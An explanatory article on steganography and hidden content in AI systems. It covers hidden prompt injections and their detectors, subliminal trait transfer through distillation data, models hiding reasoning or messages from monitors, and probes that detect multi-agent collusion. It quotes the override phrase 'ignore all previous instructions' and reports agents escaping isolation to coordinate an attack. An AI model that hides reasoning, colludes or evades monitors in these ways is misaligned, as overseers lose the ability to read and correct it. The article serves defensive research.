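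When the sender is human, the assumption most likely to fail is that the text looks like something that person would have sent. Yan and colleagues criticise the field for measuring security against text from language models instead of asking whether the message would pass as normal communication. If someone has always written short, careless emails, a polished essay from a model may attract attention even if it is statistically indistinguishable from the model's other essays. Xiang and colleagues note that text from even the best models differs statistically from human writing.

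A monitor expects an AI system to produce text from a model, but a sender hiding a message must still match the usual prompt and settings. If the model normally chooses only from its 40 most likely tokens, a token outside that list is suspicious. The sender also needs to control how each token is chosen. An ordinary language model can't do this because separate software makes the choice, but an agent that can run its own copy of a model could.

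The monitor may not know the expected distribution either. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that normal communication changes over time and with context, which makes it harder for a sender to imitate and harder for a monitor to recognise anything abnormal. A developer who records a model's prompts, settings and random draws is in a much stronger position than Simmons's warden. If the software is reproducible, the developer can rerun the model and check whether each token is the one the recorded draw should have produced. A hiding program that substitutes its own choices would fail this check even if its texts had exactly the right distribution.

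## Hidden content in what a model reads: prompts, images and training data

Someone who plants an instruction for AI systems on a web page shares no key with them, so the instruction has to work on almost any model that reads the page. It only has to be hidden from the person using the model. A monitor that inspects exactly what the model receives can therefore find the instruction, usually in plain words.

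### Instructions that people cannot see

In indirect prompt injection, a document or web page contains text that the model may take as a command, although its user never gave it. The simplest way to hide such text is to print it in the colour of the page. An attacker can also make it extremely small, place it beyond the edge of the page, cover it with a picture, or use a font that draws blanks instead of letters. A program that extracts the words from the file may still pick them all up.

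Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, found CVs with hidden text instructing the model to recommend the candidate, and research papers with hidden text asking for a favourable review. In one paper, the hidden text instructed any AI reviewer to use a certain phrase, so that the paper's authors could identify human reviewers who had used AI to write their reviews.

Some characters have no visible shape. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of the 235 control and formatting characters tested left no visible trace in a terminal, a text document or a data file. Other programs may display some of them. According to earlier work cited in *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), language models receive certain invisible characters as distinct tokens, so the information reaches the model even though the screen shows nothing.

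A monitor that flags every invisible character would raise false alarms, because many of these characters have legitimate uses. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of invisible watermarks, found that 22 of 40 languages use such characters in ordinary writing. Khmer, for example, marks the breaks between words with a zero-width space. A filter tested only on English would flag a great deal of ordinary Khmer, which is another form of cover-source mismatch.

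An attacker can also prepare an image in which text appears only after the image is shrunk. Many systems shrink large images before passing them to a model, and shrinking changes or discards most of the pixels. Someone who checks the original will not find the text, so the monitor has to check the version the model receives.

### Comparing the two views

All these tricks create a difference between what a person sees and what the model reads, and a monitor can search for that difference. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes a way to do this for web pages. A program opens the page in a browser, waits 30 seconds for it to load, finds the suspicious text and checks its size, its contrast with the background and whether anything covers it. This works for the tricks that the program is written to check for.

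Murray's program, PhantomLint, can detect hidden instructions without information about how they were hidden. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble typical injected instructions. It then makes an image of the part of the page containing each passage and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text in the image. If OCR can't find the suspicious words, a person probably can't see them either.

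Murray ran the program on 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, and it raised three alarms, all false. It also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents known to contain them. But Murray had found most of these documents by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", a phrase that is also on the program's list of ten typical phrases. The test shows that the comparison with OCR works well, but it doesn't measure how often the program would miss an instruction in unfamiliar words.

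PhantomLint's false alarm rate, about 0.09%, is low enough to be useful. If one document in 1,000 contained a hidden instruction and the program caught them all, slightly more than half of its alarms would be correct. At the same rate of hidden content, about one in 68 alarms from the winning image detector in ALASKA 1 would be correct. PhantomLint has the easier task because it looks for readable words rather than a faint statistical trace. It is slow, taking an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop.

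The monitor must also extract text the same way the model's own software does. Murray found that a common extraction program can miss text placed outside a PDF's page boundaries, while ChatGPT still reads it. A monitor who relied on that program would be comparing what a person sees with text that differs from what the model receives.

### Matched innocent documents

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, applied the image researchers' method of matched pairs to documents. They generated 4,983 one-page PDFs and made variants of them, some harmless and some with hidden instructions, for a total of 29,322 files. Their best detector combined the extracted text with information about how the file places and draws it. On documents it had not seen in training, it caught 971 of 973 hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. PromptGuard, an existing filter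 that received only the extracted text, caught about a quarter of the hidden instructions.

Without the 973 harmless variants in the matched pairs, the detector would have seemed nearly perfect. Judging by its accuracy on those pairs, nearly all of its 78 false alarms came from the variants, which gives a false alarm rate of about 8% for them and almost zero for the other harmless files.

A simple word-counting model did get a perfect score, but only because the generator had wrapped every hidden instruction in the same marker text, which the model had learned to recognise. Westfeld's perfect score in ALASKA 1, based on file timestamps, had exposed the same kind of flaw in a test.

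Unfamiliar hiding methods were also a problem for this detector, as they were for Sun and colleagues' image detectors. When Thienpreecha and Subramanian left acrostics out of the training data, the detector scored the file with the instruction higher than its harmless partner in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. With another unfamiliar method, it ranked every pair correctly but still performed poorly at its usual threshold.

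Comparing what a person sees with what the model reads would also miss an acrostic in visible text, because both receive the same letters. Cleaning the input, for example by deleting invisible characters, would not remove the acrostic either.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can affect a model even if the data contains no instructions. Developers often train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model, a practice called distillation. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues showed that the student can pick up the teacher's preferences from data that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

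In the main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls and trained a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1, on the rest. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

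Sentences can carry a preference as well. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had teacher models paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. One language model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words related to the teacher's favourite animal. A second model, checking the first, rejected only about 2% of what remained. Student models trained on paraphrases from a teacher that preferred dolphins still chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11 points for eagles, but below four for three other animals.

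Gisler and colleagues then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 18 points, almost as much as before. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so the frequent mention of dolphins did not cause the rise.

Other content filters did no better. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched such data for keywords and asked GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to judge it. Neither method predicted any effect. Yet after training on one of these datasets, a model named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader in 98.4% of its answers, up from 9.4%.

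### Teachers and students of different origin

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations, the numbers it computes internally, in a particular direction. That shift slightly changes the probabilities of everything the teacher writes, including digits. A student trained to reproduce those digits acquires a similar shift, which also makes it favour owls if it is the same model as the teacher. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the digits, the students acquired almost no preference.

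Another model represents owls along a different direction, so the same digits do not push it towards owls. In one test, adding a model's own direction for a trait made its output easier to predict. But adding directions from OLMo, an open model, made number sequences from Qwen, a model of different origin, harder to predict.

Training data selected using one model can also change the behavior of unrelated models. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, started from 740,000 existing pairs of answers, each with the better answer marked. They used a small model to select the 25,000 pairs that best fitted an instruction to flatter the user, and made a second selection for an instruction to be malicious. Training on these pairs shifted both the small model and four models unrelated to it in the intended direction.

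The effect can also depend on how a given model is trained and prompted. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, observed it when they trained a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. The result also varied with the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, a Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. Before training, the figure was 9%. A developer who tests a student without the system prompt used in training may therefore miss a trait it has acquired.

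### Is this steganography?

The teacher model that preferred owls was not sending a message, and the student model did not decode one, so this is not steganography by the usual definition. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, said in Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. He also described a deliberate version, in which someone gives a model a malicious goal and publishes its output as useful training data for others who start from the same base model. That would be steganography, but the data might look the same as in the accidental case.

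Detecting hidden content does not require knowing whether it was put there deliberately or by accident. Cachin's divergence compares the probabilities of innocent and suspect data, and does not depend on anyone's intentions. Intentions matter afterwards, because the designers of image steganography programs adapt to new detectors, while a teacher model that passes on a trait by accident does not.

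The starting weights that teacher and student share are somewhat like a key, because a student without them usually learns little from the data. But the developer who trains the student also has those weights, and can test the suspect data on the model that would learn from it.

### Using the model as the detector

Hu and colleagues do this with a method called SALVE. It looks for the system prompt under which the suspect data is most probable. If the teacher wrote the data under the prompt $s^*$, the average loss under another prompt $s$, meaning how much the data surprises the model, is

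$$L(s)=H+D\bigl(P_{s^*}\,\|\,P_{s}\bigr)$$

where H is the unavoidable randomness of the teacher's output and D is the divergence between the two distributions. The loss is lowest when s is the teacher's own prompt. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE first adjusts a string of numbers that takes the prompt's place, then asks the model to put it into words. It builds up the wording sentence by sentence and keeps the versions that best predict the data.

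On number sequences from teacher models prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A method that used a language model to propose prompts from examples never did. The loss was 0.410 under the true prompt and 0.516 under the model's default prompt. If these are averages per token in natural logarithms, as is usual, each token provides about 0.106 units of evidence for the true prompt. A monitor who already suspected that exact prompt would need only about 65 tokens to reach the threshold of 6.9 in the earlier example of Wald's test. Finding the prompt is harder, and SALVE used 10,000 examples to do it.

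Students also need many examples because the evidence in each one is noisy. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave some students the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, and a few hundred number sequences were enough to recover the teacher's internal shift almost exactly. Students trained only on tokens sampled from the teacher did much worse, even with tens of thousands of sequences. As in pooled detection, more independent samples reduce the random error, but further training on the same samples does not.

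Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, pool evidence from several datasets produced by the same teacher. They train a separate copy of the student on each dataset and record how its weights change. A trait passed on by the teacher should change every copy in much the same way, whereas the changes from learning skills such as arithmetic or summarising vary between datasets. They estimate the trait's direction as proportional to $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary, so the estimate favours consistent changes. Pevný and Ker had similarly looked for image statistics that respond to hiding but vary little among innocent users.

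When Egan and colleagues greatly exaggerated this direction in a model, it began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. But they tested only one model. The formula also always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find, so someone still has to examine the result.

Methods that start from a suspected trait are less consistent. Wang and colleagues took the average internal state that a dataset produced, added it to a model that had not been trained on that dataset, and measured how the model's answers changed. This predicted that the model would name pandas as its favourite animal 25.8% of the time after training, close to the actual 30.0%. It also predicted that the model would name New York City as its favourite place 83% of the time, but training reduced that share to 3.4%. They tried adding the state at several strengths and reported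 the best result, which a monitor could not pick without already knowing the answer.

In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to trace a known preference back to the examples responsible for it. In one Qwen model, the 30% of number sequences with the highest attribution scores were enough to produce the full preference for dogs. The scores were much less informative for elephants, and on an OLMo model they worked only for dogs.

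A developer can produce good comparison data by running the same teacher without the suspected trait. A monitor can't do this for data from an unknown teacher, so it faces the usual problem of unfamiliar sources. False alarm rates are also uncertain. In the experiment with selected pairs of answers, Hu and colleagues ran SALVE three times on unselected pairs for each of five models, and it almost always returned harmless, generic prompts. Fifteen runs are too few to reveal a false alarm rate of a few per cent. Such a rate may be tolerable for a developer who checks a few dozen datasets, but a service that screens millions of documents for concealed instructions needs a far lower one.

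The kind of trait also affects whether an audit can detect it. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that a preference for a single name leaves that name unusually probable in the finished student, so a scan of the student's vocabulary can detect it. A tendency to agree with users' false statements left no such trace. This tendency was about 63% as strong in the student as in the teacher, yet it escaped all four audits that Madl tried, in two families of models.

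## Hidden content in what a model writes: answers, reasoning and pictures

The warden in Simmons's prison can learn what an innocent letter looks like by reading other people's letters. A developer who suspects that a model is hiding content in its reasoning has nothing comparable to check against because, as Anwar and colleagues point out, the model itself determines what its normal reasoning looks like. An earlier version of the model would be a poor substitute, because further training changes how a model writes, and a detector could mistake that change for a hidden message.

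Strange wording is also an unreliable sign of hidden content. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage of reasoning from o3, an OpenAI model, with word choices so odd that the researchers cannot tell whether it was an attempt at encoded reasoning or a harmless quirk. Training can leave peculiar phrases that serve no purpose, while text produced by perfectly secure hiding contains nothing peculiar. A monitor that uses a second model to judge whether a text looks suspicious can therefore flag harmless text and miss hidden messages.

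### Measuring how much a message helps its reader

Anwar and colleagues propose a test for hidden messages that needs no innocent text for comparison. People and models hide messages to achieve something, so a hidden message should improve the decisions of a reader who can decode it more than those of a reader who cannot. The reader who can decode it is the "receiver", and the other is the "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. If a model hides its reasoning from a monitor, the receiver is the model itself.

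The monitor chooses a task with known answers and a way to score them, such as accuracy. Let $U(X)$ be the best average score a reader can achieve from the task $X$ alone, and $U(X,Z)$ the best average score when the reader also sees the message $Z$. The value of the message to that reader is

$$I=U(X,Z)-U(X)$$

The steganographic gap is the difference between its value to the receiver and its value to the sentinel. Dividing by the receiver's value gives a normalised gap:

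$$\Delta=I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{sen}},\qquad \tilde\Delta=\frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}}=1-\frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

Anwar and colleagues had models track a coin through a series of flips. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired behaviour, to make two of the models reason in code words. One wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The other could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The model with four code words was 52 percentage points more accurate when it could see its own reasoning. The model with two code words, serving as the sentinel, gained only 37 points from the same reasoning. The gap is 15 points, and the normalised gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52, or 0.29, so the sentinel got 29% less benefit from the reasoning. With a sentinel that had learned no code words, the normalised gap was 0.92.

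The gap also grew as the code got stronger. In another test, the receiver saw its original reasoning while the sentinel saw a copy with some words enciphered in Rot13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. As the share of enciphered words rose from none to all, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1.

In a third test, closer to a real threat, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while writing programs with a backdoor that a secret input would activate. Both readers had to find that input in the reasoning. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, although GPT-5 is the newer model. This may be because related models share habits that help them read each other's codes.

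All three codes look odd on the page, so these experiments do not show how well the measure would work on subtle hiding. In principle, the measure can detect even perfectly secure hiding, which, by Cachin's limit, no detector that examines only the text can do. It is also sensitive to tiny payloads, because a single hidden bit indicating which of two answers is correct could raise the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 100%. An image detector would have almost no chance of finding one bit.

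### What the monitor has to choose

The result depends heavily on the task. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so when Anwar and colleagues enciphered the reasoning without spelling out the numbers, the sentinel could still use it to predict answers, and the gap stayed near zero. In some of the texts, they had also inserted remarks suggesting that the model knew it was being evaluated. When the task was to detect those remarks, the gap rose sharply with the share of enciphered words. A monitor who tested only answer prediction would have missed this increase. Anwar and colleagues recommend using a set of tasks, each aimed at a known threat.

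The choice of sentinel matters just as much. A weak sentinel may fail to use open reasoning, which creates a gap even though nothing is hidden. A weak sentinel can also make the gap negative. One small sentinel gained more from lightly enciphered reasoning than the larger receiver did, because it started out worse at the task. A gap that persists across several capable sentinels is stronger evidence of hidden content. In the coin experiment, giving the sentinel more time to reason narrowed the gap, because the sentinel more often worked out what "Sun" and "Moon" meant.

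In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on each loan from its summary alone. The training data always treated rejecting English applicants and accepting Welsh ones as correct. Training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and penalised any mention of nationality. The model reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 70% for a rule based on income and expenses. But an untrained copy of the model could predict the decisions from the summaries equally well, so there was no positive gap. By this measure, the tone was an open signal that any capable model could read, although a person who searched the summaries only for mentions of nationality would have missed it.

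The measure also needs many examples. The gap combines four measured accuracies, and with 100 tasks each has a standard error of up to five percentage points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is up to ten points, which is too large to establish a gap of 15 points. With 1,000 tasks it falls to about three. The measure therefore suits a large set of a model's reasoning samples better than a single answer.

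The monitor must be able to replay the message to both readers and score their responses without real-world consequences. A short test will show no gap if the receiver acts on the message only weeks later. A receiver that recognises the test could also perform badly on purpose. To close the gap without attracting attention, it would have to match the sentinel's performance, so Anwar and colleagues suggest keeping the sentinel's identity secret. Dworetzky and Fridrich found a similar benefit in keeping the choice of image detector secret.

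### NEST: hiding a sequence and hiding a calculation

Anwar and colleagues had to create coded reasoning for most of these tests because current models have little ability to produce it themselves. Karpov measured that ability in NEST by separating the skill of hiding information from the skill of working out what to hide. In the counting task, the model receives a sequence of numbers and only has to hide it in an answer to an ordinary question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. The reasoning tasks require both skills.

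The code was an acrostic in which the first letter of each sentence stood for a digit, so the sequence 12, 15, 18, 21 took eight sentences. Karpov had also tried extra spaces and invisible characters, but every model tested made too many mistakes with them.

Thirty-four models from six families attempted the counting task. On sequences with four digits in total, Claude Opus 4.5 hid 92% of the numbers correctly and got the whole sequence right in 54% of trials. It hid only 79% of the numbers correctly at eight digits and 12% at 50. No model hid a complete sequence of 16 digits or more. Separate single digits were easier to hide, and Opus 4.5 hid all eight correctly every time. A monitor based on another Claude model did not notice the acrostics.

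For the reasoning tasks, five models had to solve arithmetic problems, equations or mazes while appearing only to answer an unrelated question. Karpov adjusted the difficulty for each model and kept only problems that the model could solve with open reasoning but not by answering immediately. An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was correct, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered directly and when it first wrote 400 full stops. Writing the full stops gives a model more computation without letting it record any intermediate results.

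The success rate was at most 11% for every combination of model and problem type, and zero for most. Karpov also compared hidden reasoning with the full stops, problem by problem.

| Model | Solved only with undetected hidden reasoning | Solved only after writing full stops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
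| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

Every model did better with the full stops. When told to hide their reasoning, some ignored the instruction, some refused, and others produced meaningless acrostics. The table also shows a limit of using steganalysis to monitor reasoning. Opus 4.6 solved many problems while writing a row of full stops, which contains no hidden message, so a monitor could not have learned from it how the model solved them.

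### A cover with many arbitrary choices

Karpov tested models by giving them instructions. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, also trained models to hide reasoning. They compared this with hiding a given message and with reasoning in an undisguised code. In one hidden-reasoning task, a shell game, the model had to track a ball under five cups through ten moves. The codes recorded the ball's position after each move using formatting such as bold words or line breaks.

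When the instructions supplied the positions, several models hid them accurately without arousing a monitor's suspicion. When the models had to work out the positions themselves, they usually got the first few right and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models had calculated the first few positions internally and used the code only to record them. To get later positions right, a model would have to read its own coded notes and calculate the next position from them.

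Reinforcement learning gave much the same result on a simpler five-step task. A Qwen model learned to hide given values within about a hundred training steps. But when it had to calculate the values itself, it recorded only 69% of them correctly after 760 training steps, and its accuracy was close to chance from the third value on. Training on correct examples worked better, but models needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps to learn hidden reasoning as to learn to hide messages, and several never learned hidden reasoning on some tasks.

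The exception was the knapsack problem, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. A model solves it by trying several selections of its choice, and it can record a number in binary by including or leaving out the first few items in each one. GPT-5.5 kept an accurate hidden record this way through 24 steps without any training. It gave the correct final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it could write no reasoning. None of the other eight models managed this, but the Qwen model learned to do it on a nine-step version within about 20 training steps.

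A larger Qwen model learned to keep the record even when training rewarded only the final answer. It did not have to invent the code, because it had received a description of it.

The knapsack problem helps a model hide content in the same way that gravel helps an adaptive image program. Karpov concluded that agents do not yet need monitoring for hidden reasoning that someone asks for in a prompt. Given GPT-5.5's result, that conclusion is too broad, because the need for monitoring depends on the cover. A monitor has more reason to check answers that contain long lists of arbitrary choices than short explanations in which most words follow from the question.

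In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (December 2026), Shiromani and colleagues proposed a less direct way to detect whether a model can hide its reasoning, based on transfer, the effect that training on one task has on another. They argue that knowing this would help developers assess a model's safety. The test must measure transfer from the right skill, because models can learn to hide messages and to reason in an open code without learning to reason covertly. Improvement in either of those skills would therefore be weak evidence of covert reasoning.

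### Fable's pictures and Astra's decoding

Hiding a finished message is much easier than hiding a calculation, and the strongest models can hide a message without being told how. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fifty short messages and asked it to hide each in a picture. Fable draws by writing SVG code, a list of shapes with their positions, sizes and colours, so it controls every detail of the picture.

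In 33 of the 50 pictures, Fable used height as the code. The most common scene was a night skyline in which each building stood for a letter. In another picture, the stars above a lake spelled "The monster acts on the moonshine module". A star's distance from the top gave its letter, starting at 30 for a space and increasing by 5 for each letter of the alphabet, so the first three stars, at 130, 70 and 55, spelled "The". Other pictures used the tilt of objects or their colours.

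Kezin and colleagues then showed each picture, without its code, to Fable in a new session. *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Fable recovered 39 of the 50 messages, even though the two sessions had no prearranged method. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44, including at least five that Fable had missed. With only 50 pictures, the difference could be due to chance.

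Without a key, a monitor running Fable can work out anything that the intended reader, the second Fable session, can work out. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, the receiver and the sentinel are the same, so the gap is zero. Astra's result suggests that the monitor does not need a model from the same company. A sender without a key might still hide a message from a much weaker monitor, or from one that does not check for hidden messages.

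The decoding models knew to look for a message, and they could use Python to measure the pictures. Dellinger notes that one person had to use quite leading prompts before Fable and Astra found the message in the stars. The totals come only from pictures that contained messages, so they do not give a false alarm rate. That rate may be low if an alarm requires a readable message. The building heights in a skyline with no hidden message can always be converted into letters, but those letters will hardly ever form a 40-character sentence.

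If Fable had shuffled the alphabet with a secret key for each letter, the monitor would have lost its advantage, because the stars would have given it only random letters. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* found that such help also mattered in text. The models tested could not normally hide short messages without a monitor noticing, but they could with additional help, such as an unmonitored scratchpad and a code agreed in advance.

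### Watermarks and other innocent signals

Some hidden signals in a model's output are there for good reasons. Companies can add a provenance watermark to text or pictures to recognise later what their models produced. In a common method for text, the program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two halves at every step, then makes tokens from one half slightly more likely. Suppose this raises the favoured half's share from 50% to 60%. In a text of 400 tokens, someone with the key would count about 240 favoured tokens. Text without the watermark would average 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so a count of 240 is unlikely to be chance.

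By the classical definition, this watermark is steganography, because the text carries a signal that only someone with the key can read. The text's distribution also differs from that of the model's ordinary output, so a sensitive detector trained on unmarked text could flag everything the company's model writes. Other watermarks use the key to make the random draws and leave the overall probabilities almost unchanged, much as perfectly secure hiding does. They could pass a statistical test but fail a check that reruns the model with ordinary random draws. Watermarks made of invisible characters would set off a filter for hidden instructions.

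A developer can avoid these false alarms by including its own watermark in the comparison text and in the rerun. An outside monitor without the key may know only that some signal is present. It could then miss a real payload, because it would attribute any irregularity to the watermark.

The steganographic gap avoids much of this problem because a watermark does not help anyone solve an equation or find a backdoor. A watermark would produce a gap only if the task were to identify which model wrote the text. Odd phrases left over from training also produce no gap, as long as they do not help the model reach its answers. But a model may also use private shorthand that helps it and that a sentinel cannot follow, without any intention to hide. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish this from deliberate concealment. The gap is still a useful warning for a monitor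 who needs to understand the reasoning.

### Testing the model or inspecting each output

If hidden messages are as rare as they seemed to be on eBay, a monitor who inspects every output will get mostly false alarms. Testing the model's ability to hide messages avoids this problem, because the tester asks it to hide a known message and can count how often it fails.

Schulz and colleagues describe how evidence that a model cannot disguise its reasoning can make ordinary reading of its chain of thought more trustworthy. Suppose a harmful plan is too complicated for the model to work out without writing down the steps. If the model cannot disguise those steps, and its chain of thought shows no sign of them, it is probably not working on the plan. The argument does not apply to anything the model can work out internally or while writing filler such as full stops.

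But a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one. Claude Opus 4.7 refused Karpov's initial test of hidden messages, and Schulz and colleagues excluded Claude models from most of their tests with instructions because the models refused. A refusal does not show that a model lacks the ability. A small test can also miss a rare success. Fifty trials without a success are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and at that rate a model that writes millions of answers could produce many hidden messages.

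Training can also add an ability that a model lacked when its developer tested it. *StegoBench* trained models on 18 known ways of hiding messages in text and found that the models could learn the ones that reduce to a choice at a single token, such as picking one of two synonyms. A developer therefore has to repeat the test after further training and try covers as convenient for hiding messages as the knapsack problem.

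The tests also differ in where the model has to hide something. Schulz and colleagues switched off the chain of thought and tested hiding in the answer, because models have limited control over their reasoning text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) treats this as reassuring for safety. A model that can hide a calculation in its answer may be unable to hide one in its chain of thought, at least until training gives it more control.

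Tests have already shown that models can hide short messages, so developers who want to rule such messages out still have to inspect outputs. Fable's pictures suggest that developers could ask a model at least as capable as the sender to look specifically for a message and report its content. This takes more resources than a general check for suspicious content, and it fails if the sender and the reader share a key.

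## Messages between AI agents

Companies that run groups of AI agents can learn far more about the agents' messages than an image analyst can about a photograph. They can log every prompt, message and action, and they can replay a conversation from any point, change one message and see whether the recipient behaves differently. If they run the models on their own computers, they can also record the models' internal activations.

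The log has to cover every place where agents can leave text for each other. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days.

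Even with a complete log, a monitor has no stable baseline for how agents normally write. An image analyst can collect thousands of photographs with no hidden messages from one camera and expect next month's to be similar. But agents pick up words from each other, so their normal language can change during monitoring.

### From activations to a verdict on the group

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, looked for collusion in activations instead of text. Their training data came from discussions in which two of four agents had secret instructions to work together. They recorded each agent's activations at the last token of its public messages, in several layers near the middle of the network. After rescaling these numbers, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates colluding agents from honest ones. The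 probe's weights define a direction $d$. A new agent $j$ with rescaled activations $z_j$ gets the suspicion score

$$s_j=z_j\cdot d$$

The monitor then has to combine the agents' scores into one judgment about all the agents together, without knowing which of them collude, or how many. Four agents can form 11 different colluding groups of two or more, and ten agents can form 1,013.

Rose and colleagues tried five ways of combining the evidence. The simplest takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1 give 1.95 − 0.05, or 1.9. Instead of using the scores, a third measures how similar the agents' activations are, because encoding or decoding a message may change how an agent processes the conversation. The other two train a further classifier, one on the scores and one on the activations.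 In each case, the monitor raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

Rose and colleagues know of no rule that works best in every case, and think it unlikely that one exists. Ker had found the same problem with collections of images, where the best pooling rule depended on how the sender spread the payload across them.

### Committees, office work and a card game

The training discussions covered 50 committee decisions, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. The colluders first agreed on a plan in a private channel that the monitor could not see. All four agents then discussed the case in public for three rounds and voted. Rose and colleagues discarded the runs in which the colluders did not carry out the plan, which left 36. They also ran every case without colluders.

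The probes were tested, without retraining, on two kinds of unfamiliar scenario. The first covered six kinds of office work, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing. The second was a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and used casual table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. The partners invented a new code for each of 20 games. In one game, any question meant that the partner should sit out. Another 20 games had no colluders.

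Rose and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the blackjack games, the best rule for each of four models reached 0.99 or 1.00. On the office work, the best rules reached between 0.72 and 0.93.

The best rule was not the same for every model, as the results for two of the five show.

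| Model | Blackjack: similarity of activations | Blackjack: two highest minus two lowest | Office work: similarity of activations | Office work: two highest minus two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Whoever runs a monitor has to choose a rule before knowing which runs are collusive, so they can't count on achieving the best figure in each row.

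Detection performance drops more on unfamiliar scenarios when false alarms must be rare. On the Llama model, the best rule caught only 38% of collusive office runs at a false alarm rate of 1%. On the blackjack games, one rule caught every collusive game at that rate, but 20 honest games are too few to measure a rate that low. A rule that flags none of the 20 could still have a false alarm rate of almost 14%.

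Larger groups were also harder to monitor on the office work. Taking the highest score reached 0.84 with two colluders among four Qwen agents, but did no better than guessing with two among eight. All the rules still worked almost perfectly on blackjack.

The method requires access to the activations of every agent in the group. Developers have this access for their own models, and so does anyone running a model with public weights, but customers who use a model through a company's interface do not. In the main experiments, each model also had its own probe, trained on examples of that model colluding.

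### What a reader of the table talk could find

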